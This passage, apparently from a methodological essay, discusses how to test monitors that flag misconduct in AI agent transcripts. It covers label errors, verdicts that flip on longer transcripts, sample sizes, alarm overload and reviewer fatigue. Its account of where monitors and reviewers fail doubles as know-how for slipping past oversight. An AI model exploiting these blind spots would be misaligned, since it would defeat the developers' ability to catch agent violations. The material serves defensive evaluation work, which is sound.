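Comparing the versions from step 3 with the full transcripts measures the effect of length within one task and one type of misconduct. Comparing the padded transcript with the natural one of the same length estimates how much the seam and the foreign text matter. The cuts in step 3 can leave seams too, but the harmless twins have the same ones, so a monitor that reacts to seams will also raise more false alarms.

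### Checking the labels

Mistakes in a test set can invalidate its results. Xu's first benchmark used 40 handwritten pairs of values, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else. A monitor that saw a single transcript was not supposed to be able to tell whose value it contained. Two frontier language models rated all 40 pairs as sound. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, somebody else's value was the larger or later one. Flipping a fair coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat chance just by blocking large values, and three of Xu's findings no longer held after the correction.

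Simple programs can catch such mistakes. One of Xu's checks found two pieces of filler text that contained values from the test. For a monitor test, a developer could check whether a basic classifier trained on surface features, such as the number of shell commands or the names of folders, can tell harmful transcripts from their twins. If it can, a monitor might be using the same clues.

Someone has to find the violations in natural transcripts, and reading 500,000 tokens at a normal speed would take a person more than 20 hours. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect to speed this up. It places an agent's outputs on a timeline, has a language model label each one, and links every label to its source in the transcript. In their case study, the run of almost 13 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. The five labels matched for about 82% of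 the outputs, and the timeline marks the rest so that a reviewer can look at them first.

Labels can agree and still be wrong, as Pilditch and colleagues stress, because one model can make the same mistake five times. The labels also described research activities rather than misconduct. The model saw each output with at most three outputs on either side, so it could not have recognized a linked violation such as a database command that broke a ban set hundreds of steps earlier.

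Transect also has scanners that extract recorded events without a language model, and these may be more useful for that purpose. One of them matched file reads with earlier writes by other agents and produced 922 records. A similar scanner could pair every command that touched a production system with the user's restrictions, for a person to judge.

Even a few wrong labels matter when the miss rate is low. If 2% of the transcripts labelled harmful contain no violation, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 2%.

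### Verdicts that flip

A monitor's recall can stay the same while its verdicts on individual transcripts change. Suppose it catches 900 of 1,000 violations in short transcripts and 900 of the same 1,000 in long ones. In the long transcripts, it may miss 60 violations that it caught in the short ones and catch 60 that it missed. Recall is 90% at both lengths, but the 60 new misses may include the most serious cases.

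Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in question answering. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question and compared the answers with those from the same questions without the extra text. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change. But its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 19.7 points.

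Some of a model's answers change by chance between runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers per question in each condition, estimated how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted that amount from these figures.

Adding more text usually made the changes larger, though even ten tokens had some effect. The amount of added text also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens were almost uncorrelated with those caused by 10,000. Reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

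These models were not acting as monitors, and the added text was far shorter than a long transcript. It would still be sensible to test a monitor on each violation several times at every length, changing the harmless text around it each time, and to count how often the verdict flips in each direction. Repeated runs on an identical transcript would show how many flips are due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that different models changed their answers on different questions. If monitors behave the same way, two monitors built on different models may miss different violations, which would be a reason to test them as a pair.

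### How many transcripts a test needs

To tell two miss rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

harmful transcripts at each length. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For miss rates of 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 transcripts per length. Larger differences are much easier to detect. Telling 2% from 20% takes only about 45.

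A perfect result on a small test set is weak evidence of a low miss rate. Catching all of 100 harmful transcripts cannot rule out a miss rate of about 3%, because a monitor with that rate would still catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048). To rule out a 1% miss rate at the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch 300 out of 300.

The figure of 1,140 is for a test that uses different violations at each length. Using the same violations at both lengths can reduce the number needed, because the tester then has to count only the verdicts that change. If longer transcripts turned 2% of the catches into misses and nothing else changed, about 400 violations would be enough. If 3% turned into misses while 1% became catches, the miss rate would still rise from 2% to 4%, but the test would need about 780. Reusing violations saves less when more verdicts change in both directions.

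Reusing the same harmless text reduces how much each transcript adds to the test. Suppose the tester inserts 20 violations into each of 57 sessions to get 1,140 transcripts. If a session that causes one miss is more likely to cause others, so that verdicts from the same session have a correlation of 0.1, the test is only as informative as one with about 390 independent transcripts. The tester should therefore use many sessions from many people.

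Making the transcripts and checking their labels is likely to cost more than running the monitor. A monitor the size of Llama-3-70B would take a little over five days to read 1,140 transcripts of 500,000 tokens on one H100 running at maximum speed. A reasonable compromise is to use small samples for most combinations of length, position and type of violation, and large samples for the lengths that matter most. The small samples will still reveal any large drop in performance.

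### From error rates to alarms

If a developer monitors a million transcripts a day and ten of them are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 830 hours a day.

Raising more alarms can therefore make a system less safe. If the developer's team can examine only 200 alarms a day and picks them at random, it will find a real one about every five or six days. A stricter threshold with 60% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate would raise about 106 alarms a day, six of them real, and the team could examine them all. Examining the highest-scoring alarms first would waste less of the team's time at the first threshold, but only if the real cases rank near the top.

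Confirming a false positive rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the developer can estimate this rate by running the monitor on ordinary sessions and checking which alarms are false. OpenAI's earlier monitor of its coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts on at most about one in 10,000 trajectories.

Recall is harder to measure in real use because the cases a monitor misses go unseen. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Such reports are a useful independent check, but people are most likely to report misconduct that is easy to notice.

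Reviewers may also become less careful as alarms accumulate. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents. A guard scored the risk of each action and passed those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. Each review after that lowered the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

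| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions to escalate for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates too little, and also when it escalates so much that the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan did not study human reviewers, and the result follows directly from the assumption that they tire in this way, so the numbers don't show how real teams would perform. In addition, about two thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous, whereas most real alarms are false.

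A developer can test the reviewers along with the monitor by inserting transcripts with known violations into ordinary traffic and counting how many the reviewers confirm. This test should run at the normal volume of alarms, because reviewers who know they have a small test set will probably read more carefully than they do at the end of a working day.
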